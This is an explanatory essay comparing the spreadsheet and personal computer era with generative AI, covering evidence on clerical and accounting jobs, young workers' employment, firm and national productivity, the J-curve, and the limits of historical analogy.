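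Accounting packages probably explain most of the lost clerical jobs better than spreadsheets do. A spreadsheet recalculates a plan or a summary, whereas an accounting package records an invoice once and then updates the customer's balance, the sales account and the tax due. Autor and Thompson describe an accounting clerk's core work as recording transactions, reconciling bank statements, identifying discrepancies and compiling tables. Spreadsheets help most with compiling tables, and accounting packages with recording and reconciling. The timing also fits, since QuickBooks, which became the standard package for small American firms, came out in 1992, and the number of full-time clerks in the FRED series fell by about 10% between 2000 and 2004, more than twenty years after VisiCalc.

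Regulation also created work for accountants. After the collapse of Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required managers of listed companies to assess the companies' controls over financial reporting, and required auditors of larger companies to check that assessment. Companies would have needed more accountants for this even without the spreadsheet. Economic growth also increased the number of businesses with accounts to prepare.

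Some of the change may be in job titles alone. If a clerk learns to use a spreadsheet, starts preparing forecasts and becomes a "staff accountant", the statistics show one clerical job lost and one accounting job gained, although the same person still works there. A hundred thousand such moves would explain a quarter of the commonly cited loss in clerical jobs and a sixth of the gain in accounting jobs. The government also revised its list of occupations several times during these years, which makes it harder to track any one occupation.

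### What Harford and others conclude

Harford interprets the figures more carefully than many people who repeat them. He writes for the BBC that it hardly matters whether 600,000 is more than 400,000, because automation sometimes creates jobs and sometimes destroys them. He is more interested in how automation changes the work that remains. The spreadsheet took over the dullest parts of a demanding job. He compares it with the Jennifer Unit, a headset that gives warehouse workers one tiny instruction after another, removing the last interesting part of a job that was already dull.

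In February 2024 Harford applied the story to AI in a *Financial Times* essay, *What the Birth of the Spreadsheet Can Teach Us about Generative AI*. In a passage quoted in *Is AI Another VisiCalc Moment?* (Arnold, 2024), Harford warns about misuse. Accountants had built error checks into their work over centuries, but spreadsheets let people without that training do similar calculations, often "without really understanding what the tool is doing or why". Economists selected the wrong cells, and Excel turned biologists' gene names into dates. Harford finds the parallel with generative AI alarmingly close.

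This comparison is stronger than the one about jobs because it does not depend on uncertain counts. It also covers a part of the bookkeeper's work that the job figures leave out, which was noticing mistakes. When a manager started doing the sums alone, nobody necessarily took over that part. Arnold himself doubts the comparison, partly because people do the work in a spreadsheet, whereas AI does much of its work without them.

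In *Tech Has Never Caused a Job Apocalypse. Don't Bet on It Now*, the *Wall Street Journal* columnist Greg Ip (2026) uses the same history to make a bolder argument. He writes that the number of accountants and financial analysts rose by more than the number of bookkeepers fell. He adds other occupations that survived a threatening technology, such as translators, whose number in the United States has risen 73% since Google Translate appeared in 2006. These examples show that predictions of job losses can be wrong, but they include only occupations that survived. The Bureau of Labor Statistics review also listed the occupations that lost the most jobs between 1972 and 1980, including telephone operators and stenographers.

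### Why automation can raise pay or lower it

Autor and Thompson explain why clerks with similar exposure to computers can have different outcomes. Most occupations bundle together tasks of varying difficulty, and in their model each worker must be able to do all the tasks that machines have not taken over. Some bundles are hard to break up. For example, professionals file their own travel expenses because only they know what each receipt was for. Tasks that require expertise, which Autor and Thompson define as special training or knowledge, pay better and keep out people who lack it.

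The effect of automating part of a job depends on whether the computer takes over the easier or the harder tasks. Accounting clerks lose basic bookkeeping and keep the problems that need judgement, such as working out why two sets of accounts don't match. The average task becomes harder, so fewer people are qualified for the job, and each of them gets more done. The model predicts that, relative to the economy as a whole, pay rises and the number of jobs falls.

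Computers have the opposite effect on inventory clerks, who keep track of a company's stock. The computer takes over the tasks that required training, such as calculating prices and compiling stock lists. Counting, shelving and weighing remain, and almost anyone can learn to do them. More people can enter the occupation, so employment rises and pay falls. Autor and Thompson's estimates for the two occupations match both predictions.

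| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Jobs in 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Change in jobs | −32% | +175% |
| Typical hourly pay in 1980, adjusted for inflation | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Typical hourly pay in 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |
| Change in pay | +39% | −13% |

The economists tested the idea on 303 occupations, since two could fit it by chance. They compared government descriptions of each occupation's tasks from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They rated a task's difficulty by the vocabulary of its description, since descriptions of specialised work tend to use uncommon words specific to one field. Pay rose in occupations that lost easy tasks and fell in those that lost hard ones, and employment moved in the opposite direction. The number of tasks mattered separately, with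 occupations growing when they gained tasks and shrinking when they lost them.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the number of accounting clerks fell because too few people were qualified. There may have been less for them to do. Ten clerks might each spend 25 hours a week adding and copying figures and 15 hours resolving discrepancies. If software does the adding and copying, four clerks can handle the remaining 150 hours. The firm will need all ten only if it wants about 2.7 times as much bookkeeping as before. Autor and Thompson's model assumes that demand responds strongly when work gets cheaper, but they acknowledge in a footnote that saturated demand is a plausible alternative.

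As a rough check, multiplying their figures for jobs and hourly pay shows that all accounting clerks together earned about $21 million an hour in 1980 and $20 million in 2018. Employers did not spend more on clerks as clerks became more productive, even though the economy more than doubled in size. The reason matters to anyone planning to retrain clerks. If qualified clerks were scarce, training more people would fill vacancies, but if firms already had all the bookkeeping they wanted, it would mainly push down pay.

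The 39% figure also does not mean that a typical clerk of 1980 got a large raise. If the lowest-paid clerks left the occupation, average pay would have risen even without raises for those who stayed.

### Computers, pencils and pay

One way to measure a tool's effect is to compare people who use it with people who do not. Krueger did this with the government's 1984 and 1989 surveys, using about 13,000 workers in each year who had reported their pay. In 1989, people who used a computer at work earned 38% more an hour than people who did not. But they were better educated and worked in different occupations, so he compared increasingly similar workers.

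| What Krueger held constant, 1989 | Extra hourly pay of computer users |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38% |
| Education, experience, sex, union membership and other personal characteristics | about 20% |
| The same, plus 8 broad occupations | 18% |
| The same, with 44 narrower occupations instead | 14% |
| The same, plus 48 industries | 11% |

The gap shrank at every step but did not disappear, and Krueger tentatively concluded that computer skills raised pay. He found some support in the gap's not having narrowed since 1984, when far fewer people used computers. If employers had given the first machines to their best workers, the advantage should have shrunk as less exceptional workers got them too. Workers who used computers for bookkeeping or inventory control gained slightly less than the average computer user, and those who used e-mail gained the most. Krueger thought e-mail users probably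 gained the most because many were senior executives, which suggests that some of the premium reflected the job rather than the skill.

John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke tested that suspicion in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited* (1997). They used three large West German surveys, from 1979, the mid-1980s and the early 1990s, which asked workers about many tools besides computers. With controls similar to Krueger's, computer users earned roughly 12% to 19% more than other workers, depending on the year. People who used a pen or pencil at work earned roughly 12% to 14% more. The surveys also showed a wage premium for people who sat down at work.

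A pencil would not plausibly make a bricklayer 12% more valuable to a company. Pencils and chairs are common in well-paid office jobs, and the surveys did not record everything that makes those jobs well paid. Computers could be linked to higher pay for the same reason. A comparison like Krueger's therefore cannot reliably measure the effect of computers on pay, though computers may still have affected it.

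By Krueger's estimates, using a computer raised pay as much as two extra years of schooling. *Computers and the Wage Structure*, from the Levy Economics Institute, also objects that few office workers needed anything like two years to learn a word processor. Spitz-Oener (2007) writes in *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* that the pencil result was so damaging that research on the question "effectively came to a halt", and reopens the question with a later round of the German survey.

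A survey that found higher pay among ChatGPT users today would have the same weakness. The better studies of generative AI measure whether employment or pay changed after the technology arrived.

### Young workers in American payrolls

The most discussed of these studies, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP. It covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could plausibly help with or take over. Software development and customer service rank high.

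They found no general loss of jobs. Employment in their sample grew by about 6% between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. This is consistent with the history of the spreadsheet, since total employment kept growing after 1980 while the number of clerks fell.

Among people aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen by about 11% since November 2022 in the more exposed occupations and grown by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations is now 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

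The popular account of bookkeepers and accountants leaves out age, so it could not have predicted this. Autor and Thompson's theory predicts it better, because beginners often do the routine work that is easiest to check, and if AI takes over that work, what remains needs experience. Brynjolfsson and colleagues similarly suggest that AI can more easily replace knowledge learned from books than knowledge picked up on the job. Employment also fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and held steady or grew where they use it to help them do the tasks themselves.

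Accounting clerks' pay rose by 39% over 38 years as their numbers fell. Pay in occupations exposed to AI has not followed that pattern so far, though it may be too early to tell. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that firms are adjusting employment rather than base pay. The number of young workers in these occupations is already falling faster than the number of clerks did, by about 3% a year compared with about 1%. The clerks' decline was slow enough for retirements to absorb much of it.

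It is less certain that AI caused that decline. Experienced workers in the same occupations provide some evidence that it did, serving as a test much like the German pencils. If higher interest rates or some other problem had hit software companies and call centres in general, older employees should have suffered too, but their employment did not diverge. The gap also remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

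But exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for how much education each occupation requires, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. They present their results as early warning signs rather than estimates of AI's effect. That seems right, although the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked and is becoming harder to explain without AI.

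### Why Denmark looks different

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations about AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours through December 2024. They compared changes in pay for workers and workplaces that took up chatbots with changes for those that did not, whereas Krueger compared pay at a single moment. Measuring changes keeps any advantage the adopters already had out of the comparison.

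The study found no effect on earnings or hours, and the data rule out effects larger than 2%. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reported the same for early-career jobs and heavy chatbot users. But most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots in some form, and many workers had new tasks, such as overseeing AI output.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Danish records stop eighteen months before the American ones. Humlum and Vestergaard also examine whether AI changed pay and hours for the people and workplaces that adopted it, while the American study measures how many young people work in each occupation. Employers' earnings records leave out graduates who were never hired. But if Danish firms with chatbots had cut hiring sharply, total hours at those workplaces should have fallen, and they did not. Either the effect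 had not reached Denmark by the end of 2024, or something other than AI explains part of the American gap.

The spreadsheet case suggests that finding no effect after two years doesn't rule out a later one. In the autumn of 1981, two years after VisiCalc's launch, the IBM PC had been on sale for only a few months. A study of bookkeepers' pay at that point would almost certainly have found no effect, yet the number of bookkeepers later fell by a third. However, chatbots spread much further in their first two years than spreadsheets did, so the Danish result is stronger evidence than a similar result in 1981 would have been.

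### Layoffs and the accountants' turn

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, *Fortune* reported in December 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, out of more than 1.5 million layoffs and dismissals in an ordinary month. The count could be too high, because blaming AI may sound better to investors than admitting to weak sales. It could also greatly understate lost opportunities, because it omits jobs that companies never advertise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap among young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring.

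Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its usual trend. Comparing that figure with the 208,000 layoffs has the same problem as comparing the 600,000 accountants with the 400,000 clerks, because the people who gain jobs are largely not the people who lose them. Goldman sees AI reducing jobs in marketing, graphic design and customer service, and few laid-off graphic designers will become electricians.

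Accountants, the winners in the usual story of the spreadsheet, may also do worse with generative AI. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *AI and the Accounting Profession* describes a study in which firms that hired people with both accounting and AI skills cut back on hiring for traditional accounting work in tax, audit and financial reporting. These firms also filed their annual reports about five days sooner, and a typical firm's audit costs fell by about $425,000. Firms that invest in AI may differ from others in other ways, so the figures don't prove that AI is responsible. But language models can draft the interpretation of results, work that spreadsheets left to accountants when they automated the arithmetic.

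American accounting firms are still growing, mostly by hiring staff other than accountants and auditors. According to CPA Trendlines' *The Fastest-Growing Jobs in Accounting Are Not Accounting Jobs* (2026), they have added 3,930 accountants and auditors since 2021, compared with 12,250 sales representatives and 11,140 financial managers.

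## Whether productivity rose

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow, who won the Nobel prize that October for his work on economic growth, reviewed a book on American manufacturing for the *New York Times*. He noted that what everybody felt to be a technological revolution had come with slower productivity growth, and added that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." His remark became the standard statement of the productivity paradox.

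Eight years later US productivity growth nearly doubled, and economists attributed much of the increase to computers. People who expect generative AI to raise productivity only after a delay are thinking of this sequence. It shows that a large gain can follow a long period without one. Whether AI will follow the same pattern depends on what delayed the gains from computers.

### Before, during and after the rise

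Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. In a 2017 article on the later slowdown, the economist Chad Syverson gave the following averages for the United States.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.7% |
| 1974–1994 | 1.5% |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% |
| 2005–2015 | 1.3% |

Output per hour grew 2.8% a year for ten years instead of 1.5%, which left it about 14% higher than it would otherwise have been. Growth then fell back, although businesses kept buying computers.

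Economists use growth accounting, which divides growth among its sources, to estimate how much computers contribute to productivity growth. If owners of computers earn 2% of national income from them, and computing equipment per hour worked grows by 25% a year, the estimated contribution is 2% of 25%, or half a percentage point of growth a year. Economists count improvements in the making of computers and chips separately.

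Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel of the Federal Reserve applied this method in 2000. They found that productivity growth had risen by about one percentage point between the first and second halves of the 1990s, and that using information technology and producing computers accounted for about two-thirds of the rise. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University was more skeptical, arguing that most of the lasting improvement was in the manufacture of durable goods, including computers. His position became harder to defend after 2000, when spending on technology collapsed but productivity kept growing quickly.

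None of these studies isolates the effect of the spreadsheet. A 2001 McKinsey Global Institute report traced nearly all of the late-1990s productivity rise to six industries, including chips, computers, telecoms and retail, and attributed much of the retail gains to Wal-Mart's management. The period provides good evidence that computing raised productivity, but very little evidence about VisiCalc's effect.

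Growth accounting also makes the paradox less puzzling. Oliner and Sichel calculated in 1994 that computers made up only about 2% of the equipment and buildings that American businesses owned. Even very profitable computers could not have moved the national productivity figures much in 1987, when Solow described the paradox and most office workers still did not have a computer.

### Electric motors and redesigned factories

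The economic historian Paul David offered a different explanation in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not pass half until the early 1920s. Manufacturing productivity surged that decade. David estimated that the spread of motors could account statistically for about half of the acceleration.

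A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the motion from the shaft to each machine. Owners had to place machines where the belts could reach them, often on several floors around the engine. Many of the first owners to electrify replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts and belts. They saved some fuel, but their factories worked much as before.

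The larger gains came when owners put a small motor on every machine. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the rest, and build cheaper factories on a single floor. But this often required a new building. An owner whose old factory still made money had good reason to wait until it wore out.

An office that gives its staff a chatbot to write the same reports for the same meetings is like the factories David described, which replaced the steam engine but kept the shafts. His explanation suggests looking for early gains in new and fast-growing firms, which have little to reorganise. Baily and colleagues cite research finding that earlier kinds of AI spread mostly among firms that needed less reorganisation, such as those that had been digital from the start. They expect these firms to lead with generative AI too, but leave open whether other firms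 will reorganise.

### The J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson developed a theory of how reorganising around a new technology distorts measured productivity. Statisticians record a firm's purchase of a computer as an investment, but they mostly miss the months its employees spend redesigning their procedures around it. During those months, the firm appears to produce less with the same labour. When the new procedures later raise output, it appears to produce more without having invested in the improvement. Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs, forming a J on a graph.

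An imaginary firm has ten workers, each of whom produces $100,000 of output a year. For two years, one of them reorganises the work instead of producing. From the third year, all ten produce again, each making 8% more than before. The last column counts the reorganisation as output, valued at the $100,000 a year the firm gave up for it.

| Year | Workers producing | Workers reorganising | Recorded output per worker | Output per worker, counting the reorganisation |
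|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | $108,000 | $108,000 |

Recorded productivity falls by 10%, stays there for a year, and then jumps by 20%. The fall is misleading because the firm was building something useful during that time, and the jump overstates the real improvement, which is 8% over the starting level.

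If the reorganisation fails and output per worker returns to $100,000 in year 3, the recorded figures for years 1 and 2 are the same as if it had succeeded. An observer in year 2 therefore cannot tell from productivity whether the firm is about to gain 8% or has wasted $200,000.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson therefore needed another way to measure the hidden investment, and used the stock market. If investors pay far more for a firm than its recorded assets are worth, the firm may own something valuable that nobody has recorded. They estimated that counting the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software would have put US productivity at the end of 2017 about 16% above the official level. (They used total factor productivity, which allows for equipment as well as hours.)

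Using the same method on AI today would be risky because share prices already include investors' hopes for the technology, so a high price could reflect either a valuable reorganisation or a mistaken forecast. According to a July note from the Federal Reserve (2026), financial markets respond strongly to news about AI, while data on output and jobs show limited signs of broad change.

### Trials of single tasks

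Researchers have run many trials comparing people with and without generative AI. Economists in the early 1980s had no such trials for spreadsheets, so the evidence on individual productivity is better for AI than for VisiCalc.

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, then at MIT, gave 453 professionals writing tasks like those they did at work, such as press releases and brief reports, and offered ChatGPT to a randomly chosen half. That group took 40% less time, and graders who did not know who had used ChatGPT rated the group's work 18% better. However, the tasks were short and required no knowledge of a particular employer or its customers.

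Imas describes two larger studies with different results. In one, a company gave an AI assistant to 5,172 customer-support agents, and their productivity rose by 15% on average and by 30% to 35% among the less experienced. The best fifth of agents gained little speed and gave slightly worse answers. This was not a randomized trial, but the company introduced the assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with agents still waiting for it.

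The other study was a randomised trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, who could ask an AI mentor anything over WhatsApp. On average it made no difference. Revenue rose by more than 15% among owners whose businesses were already doing well and fell by about 8% among those doing badly. The mentor gave both groups similar advice, but the struggling owners asked about harder and vaguer problems, where its advice was less useful. The Kenyan owners also had to decide for themselves what to use the AI for, as most people with a chatbot do, whereas the support centre's software was built into a job that the company had already defined.

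The best-known negative result comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. In the first half of 2025, it recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on established open-source projects. They completed 246 tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years and expected AI to cut their time by 24%, according to METR's abstract, which Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces. In the result Willison quotes, they took 19% longer with AI.

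These programmers knew their own code extremely well, so the tools of early 2025 could offer them less than they could offer a newcomer. Willison's theory is that programmers need much more practice with AI tools than people expect before they benefit. The sample of sixteen people was also small. The finding about self-assessment has held up better. After the trial, the programmers still believed that AI had made them 20% faster, and many other figures on AI and productivity depend on people judging their own speed.

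METR tried again in August 2025, with more programmers and newer tools. In an update the following February, METR (2026) said that the new data were unreliable, mainly because many more programmers declined to take part if it meant working without AI. If AI would halve the time for five of a programmer's ten tasks and make no difference to the rest, and she kept those five out of the trial, METR would find no effect. METR thinks it likely that AI was speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. But it calls its data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the increase, in a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026).

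The 19% slowdown is therefore out of date. The refusals show that programmers value the tools, much as Tandy's managers showed that they valued VisiCalc by buying a rival's computer to run it. But a tool can make work more pleasant without making it faster.

### From tasks to firms

Faster work on a task does not automatically raise a firm's output, as Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee in June. If a programmer spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and AI halves that time, she saves five hours, or 12.5% of her week. But if her code then waits for a colleague to review it, customers may not get anything sooner.

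Chen and Stratton studied 100,000 engineers, who were slow to take up AI tools. According to Imas, they found that engineers at firms that bought the tools did 8.5% more coding and finished tasks 8.7% faster, with no measurable loss of quality. Output did not rise across the firms as a whole. It rose at firms that sell software, but not at firms such as banks and retailers, which write software for their own use and may not need more of it when their programmers work faster.

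The broadest evidence on firms comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia. The survey was conducted between November 2025 and January 2026 with the help of three central banks. In the paper's March 2026 version, 89% of executives said AI had made no difference to productivity, defined as sales per employee, over the past three years. The average effect was a gain of 0.29%.

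| | Past three years | Next three years, as executives expect |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with no effect on productivity | 89% | 60% |
| Average effect on productivity | +0.29% | +1.4% |
| Average expected by US firms | | about +2.3% |

The averages are rough because executives chose among five answers, such as "small" for an effect below 5% and "large" for one above it. The researchers counted every small effect as 2.5% and every large one as 7.5%. For the next three years, 25% of firms expected a small gain and 12% a large one. Those two groups contribute about 0.6 and 0.9 percentage points to the average, so more than half of the expected gain comes from the 12% of firms that expected a large one. If a large gain meant 15% for those firms, the average would be over 2%. An executive whose firm had gained 0.2% might also reasonably have answered "no effect".

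Even so, 1.4% over three years is less than half a percentage point a year. The rise of the late 1990s was about one point a year and lasted much longer. These executives expect generative AI and other kinds of AI together to raise productivity more slowly through 2028 than computers did then. They have accurately forecast their own firms' sales and staff numbers a year ahead, but forecasting the effect of a new technology over three years is harder.

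The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's figures on the AI that firms expect to use come from a later round of this survey. The researchers revised the paper in October 2026.

A similar American survey of nearly 750 executives, described in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), is slightly more encouraging. The executives reported productivity gains and expected larger ones in 2026. In an article for RIETI, a Japanese research institute, the researchers compare these gains with those of the 1990s information technology boom, which came in large part from giving each worker more computing equipment. Firms now mostly rent AI from its makers, so they report little new equipment of their own.

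In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), Mark Ma reports finding no measurable link between managers' optimism about AI and their firms' productivity, so executives' enthusiasm is much weaker evidence of productivity gains than either survey.

### The 95% figure and Google's own programmers

The most quoted number about firms rests on much weaker evidence. *The GenAI Divide*, published in July 2025 by Project NANDA, a group at MIT, said that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Newspapers often reported this as a 95% failure rate for pilot projects. The report was based on a review of about 300 publicly disclosed projects, interviews with people at 52 organisations and 153 survey responses from senior leaders at conferences.

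The report's figures do not support the newspapers' claim that 95% of pilots failed. It found that 60% of organisations had considered an AI tool built for a specific business task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into successful use. The 95% therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, one in four succeeded. Many more organisations, about 40%, had put general chatbots such as ChatGPT into use.

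Critics also objected that the sample was small and not random, and that the report counted a project as successful only if it had a marked effect on productivity or profit within months, a standard most investments in reorganisation would not meet. Project NANDA also develops technology for the kind of AI agents that the report recommends. The report is reasonable evidence that many companies struggled with custom AI tools in early 2025, but it is not a reliable measure of how often such projects fail.

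Staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, know the technology well, and AI writes most of the laboratory's production code. But in October 2026 the laboratory reported that this had not significantly sped up its own progress in AI, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal measure of its models' capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

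Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, gave a different impression a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International reported. Both statements could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI's help may be keeping progress at its old speed. But in that case outsiders can infer little from the steady trend about how much AI contributes, and must rely on the company's account.

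### The national figures

In late 2024, Bick and colleagues asked people who used generative AI at work how many more hours they would have needed that week to do the same work without it. The average answer was 5.4% of their working hours, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week. About a quarter of workers used generative AI for their jobs, so the saving across all workers was 1.4% of hours. Using a standard model of the economy, the economists estimated that this saving could raise productivity by 1.1%.

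They are right to call this a potential gain. The programmers in METR's study misjudged whether AI had helped them, and employees who finish early may not use the time to do more work. This may partly explain why workers report savings several times larger than the 0.29% that executives see in their firms. But many more workers use generative AI now than in 2024, and agents can do longer tasks, so the saving is probably larger now.

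National productivity has been growing faster. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) reports that it rose by 2.7% in 2024, compared with an average of 1% to 1.5% a year since the early 2000s. AI would account for less than half of that difference even if the full 1.1% had arrived within ChatGPT's first two years, because it would have added only about half a percentage point a year.

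*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the recent improvement mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues, who completed most of their analysis at the Federal Reserve in June 2026, still think large and lasting effects are likely.

Other attempts to find an effect in 2026 gave mixed results. *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs found no such relationship in the economy as a whole, but did find gains of about 30% in two uses, customer support and software development. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026), from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, found that AI raised productivity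 in its main model of American industries, but the result was less robust in an alternative model.

### How long can a delay last?

So far, generative AI looks much as computers did in 1987, with clear gains in some tasks and little sign of them in the national figures. Optimists reply that this is normal, and they are right that it isn't strong evidence against AI. But it isn't evidence for AI either, since technologies that never raised productivity also showed no gain in their early years. People remember computers and electric motors because their gains eventually came.

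The length of the delay also depends heavily on the starting point. Baily and colleagues count about fifty years from the invention of the transistor to the surge in productivity, but counting from the IBM PC gives fourteen.

| Starting point | Years until the rise of 1995 | The same delay after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor, 1947 | 48 | 2070 |
| Apple II, 1977 | 18 | 2040 |
| VisiCalc, 1979 | 16 | 2038 |
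| IBM PC, 1981 | 14 | 2036 |

It would be fairer to measure the delay by how widely people used the technology, because an optimist who can choose any row of the table, and switch to a later date when one passes, has made no prediction. Manufacturing productivity surged at about the time electric motors began to supply more than half of factory power. About half of American workers used a computer by 1997, two years after productivity growth rose. In some surveys, close to half of workers now use generative AI, so by this measure the gains should start to show within a few years.

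The strongest reply is that workers still use generative AI lightly. Bick and colleagues estimate that they used it for no more than about 5% of working hours in late 2024. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) similarly states that a minimal effect on national productivity was to be expected while adoption was low. This argument is better than an appeal to history because it can be proved wrong. If workers use AI for a fifth of their hours and output per hour still has not risen, low use will no longer explain the missing gains.

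Another test would be to compare industries. Kevin Stiroh, then at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found in 2002 that productivity had accelerated more in industries that had invested heavily in information technology than in others. If AI follows the same path, productivity should accelerate more in industries that use it heavily, such as software and finance. This comparison is more informative than the national average, which also depends on many things unrelated to AI. Baily and colleagues point out that the gains from older information technology may be fading, in which case generative AI would have to make a real contribution just to keep national productivity growth at its current rate.

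The J-curve gives reason to expect later productivity gains only if firms are making hidden investments in reorganisation now. Two surveys cited by Imas suggest many may not be. In one by the staffing company ManpowerGroup, 56% of workers said they had received no recent training, and in one by the Boston Consulting Group, only 36% felt properly trained to use AI. However, both companies sell related services, and training is only part of reorganisation.

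A few people have made forecasts with dates. Brynjolfsson has bet Gordon $400 that US productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year through the 2020s. The result won't show whether AI was responsible, since growth had already picked up for other reasons. The executives surveyed in *Firm Data on AI* made a more specific forecast, about AI's effect on their own firms. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat the survey twice a year. If executives still report a three-year gain of about 0.3% at the end of 2028, the increase they expected will not have come, and anyone who still calls it delayed should have to give a new date for it.

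## How alike are the technologies?

An analogy between two technologies supports a forecast only if they share the features that caused the earlier outcome. Anyone who expects the gains from AI to arrive late because the gains from computers did is assuming that AI shares whatever caused that delay. Many other similarities are irrelevant to the forecast. For example, Apple and OpenAI both began near San Francisco, but that isn't why businesses found a use for the Apple II.

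In the 1960s the British philosopher of science Mary Hesse sorted such features into three groups: the positive analogy (known likenesses between two things), the negative analogy (known differences), and the neutral analogy (features not yet known to be either). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons circle the nucleus in fixed orbits. The model worked well for hydrogen, which has one electron. Whether it fit atoms with more electrons was part of the neutral analogy until physicists tried it on them and it failed.

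The neutral analogy is the reason to make a comparison. In a passage on CAUSEweb's *Hesse on Models*, Hesse says that an analogy can suggest how to extend a theory because "more is known about the analogy than is known about the subject matter". We know how the personal computer turned out, so we can use its history to decide what to look for in AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* likewise describes analogies as aids to discovery. For an analogy to count as evidence, Hesse also wanted a causal connection between the features two things are known to share and the feature being predicted.

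An important similarity between personal computers and generative AI is that many people got hold of a general-purpose machine before they knew what to do with it. An obvious difference is price. The most important unknown is whether people will need a separate product for each use of AI, as they needed a separate program for each use of a computer.

### One product for each use

In April 2024, Benedict Evans wrote that the spreadsheet VisiCalc let accountants do a week's work in an afternoon, and that they wanted to buy it as soon as they saw it. A lawyer might have called it amazing but suggested showing it to the bookkeeper. Lawyers needed a word processor, and graphic designers needed programs for page layout and image editing, which took longer to arrive. Evans felt the way the lawyer did about chatbots after trying them for 18 months.

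He saw two problems. The narrower one was that the models were not yet good enough. He wanted to know how many Americans had worked as elevator operators in each year or decade, and chatbots could not tell him, so he typed in the figures by hand from old statistical yearbooks. Better models can solve this problem, and an agent with a browser can now do much of this searching.

The other problem does not depend on how good the models are. Bricklin had to realise that software could do the work of a paper spreadsheet, build the program, and persuade accountants to buy it. AI may make building the program almost free, but somebody still has to do the rest. People already think of doing their taxes as a task, but Evans argues that most of what companies have automated was work that nobody thought of as a separate task until someone tried to sell them software for it.

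Evans's evidence is the number of programs that companies buy. A large company uses hundreds, and many do something that an employee could in principle do in Excel. Carta, which Evans values at $4 billion, manages what he calls one spreadsheet for a firm's finance chief. He therefore suggested that language models might need thousands of dedicated products, each containing a model and built around one problem, much as start-ups once built products around databases.

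In September 2026 Evans returned to the argument and added that it is difficult to get other people to change. A better way to pay suppliers might affect 500 people in five departments, so it would need a formal decision, a purchase and perhaps 18 months of selling. By the time he wrote, most big companies had given their staff a chatbot. A few employees used it a lot, more used it a couple of times a week, and many hardly used it at all. Evans says a company would have had mostly the same problem if it had given everyone a PC and Lotus 1-2-3 in 1983. That would have been sensible, but it would not have reorganised how the company processed its invoices.

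This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because hardly any company did that in 1983. Even in the workplaces where personal computers were most common, fewer than one in ten white-collar workers had one in 1984, according to Gartner's figures. Evans is describing what he thinks would have happened. His argument about the decades that followed is better supported, since companies did buy specialised programs one at a time.

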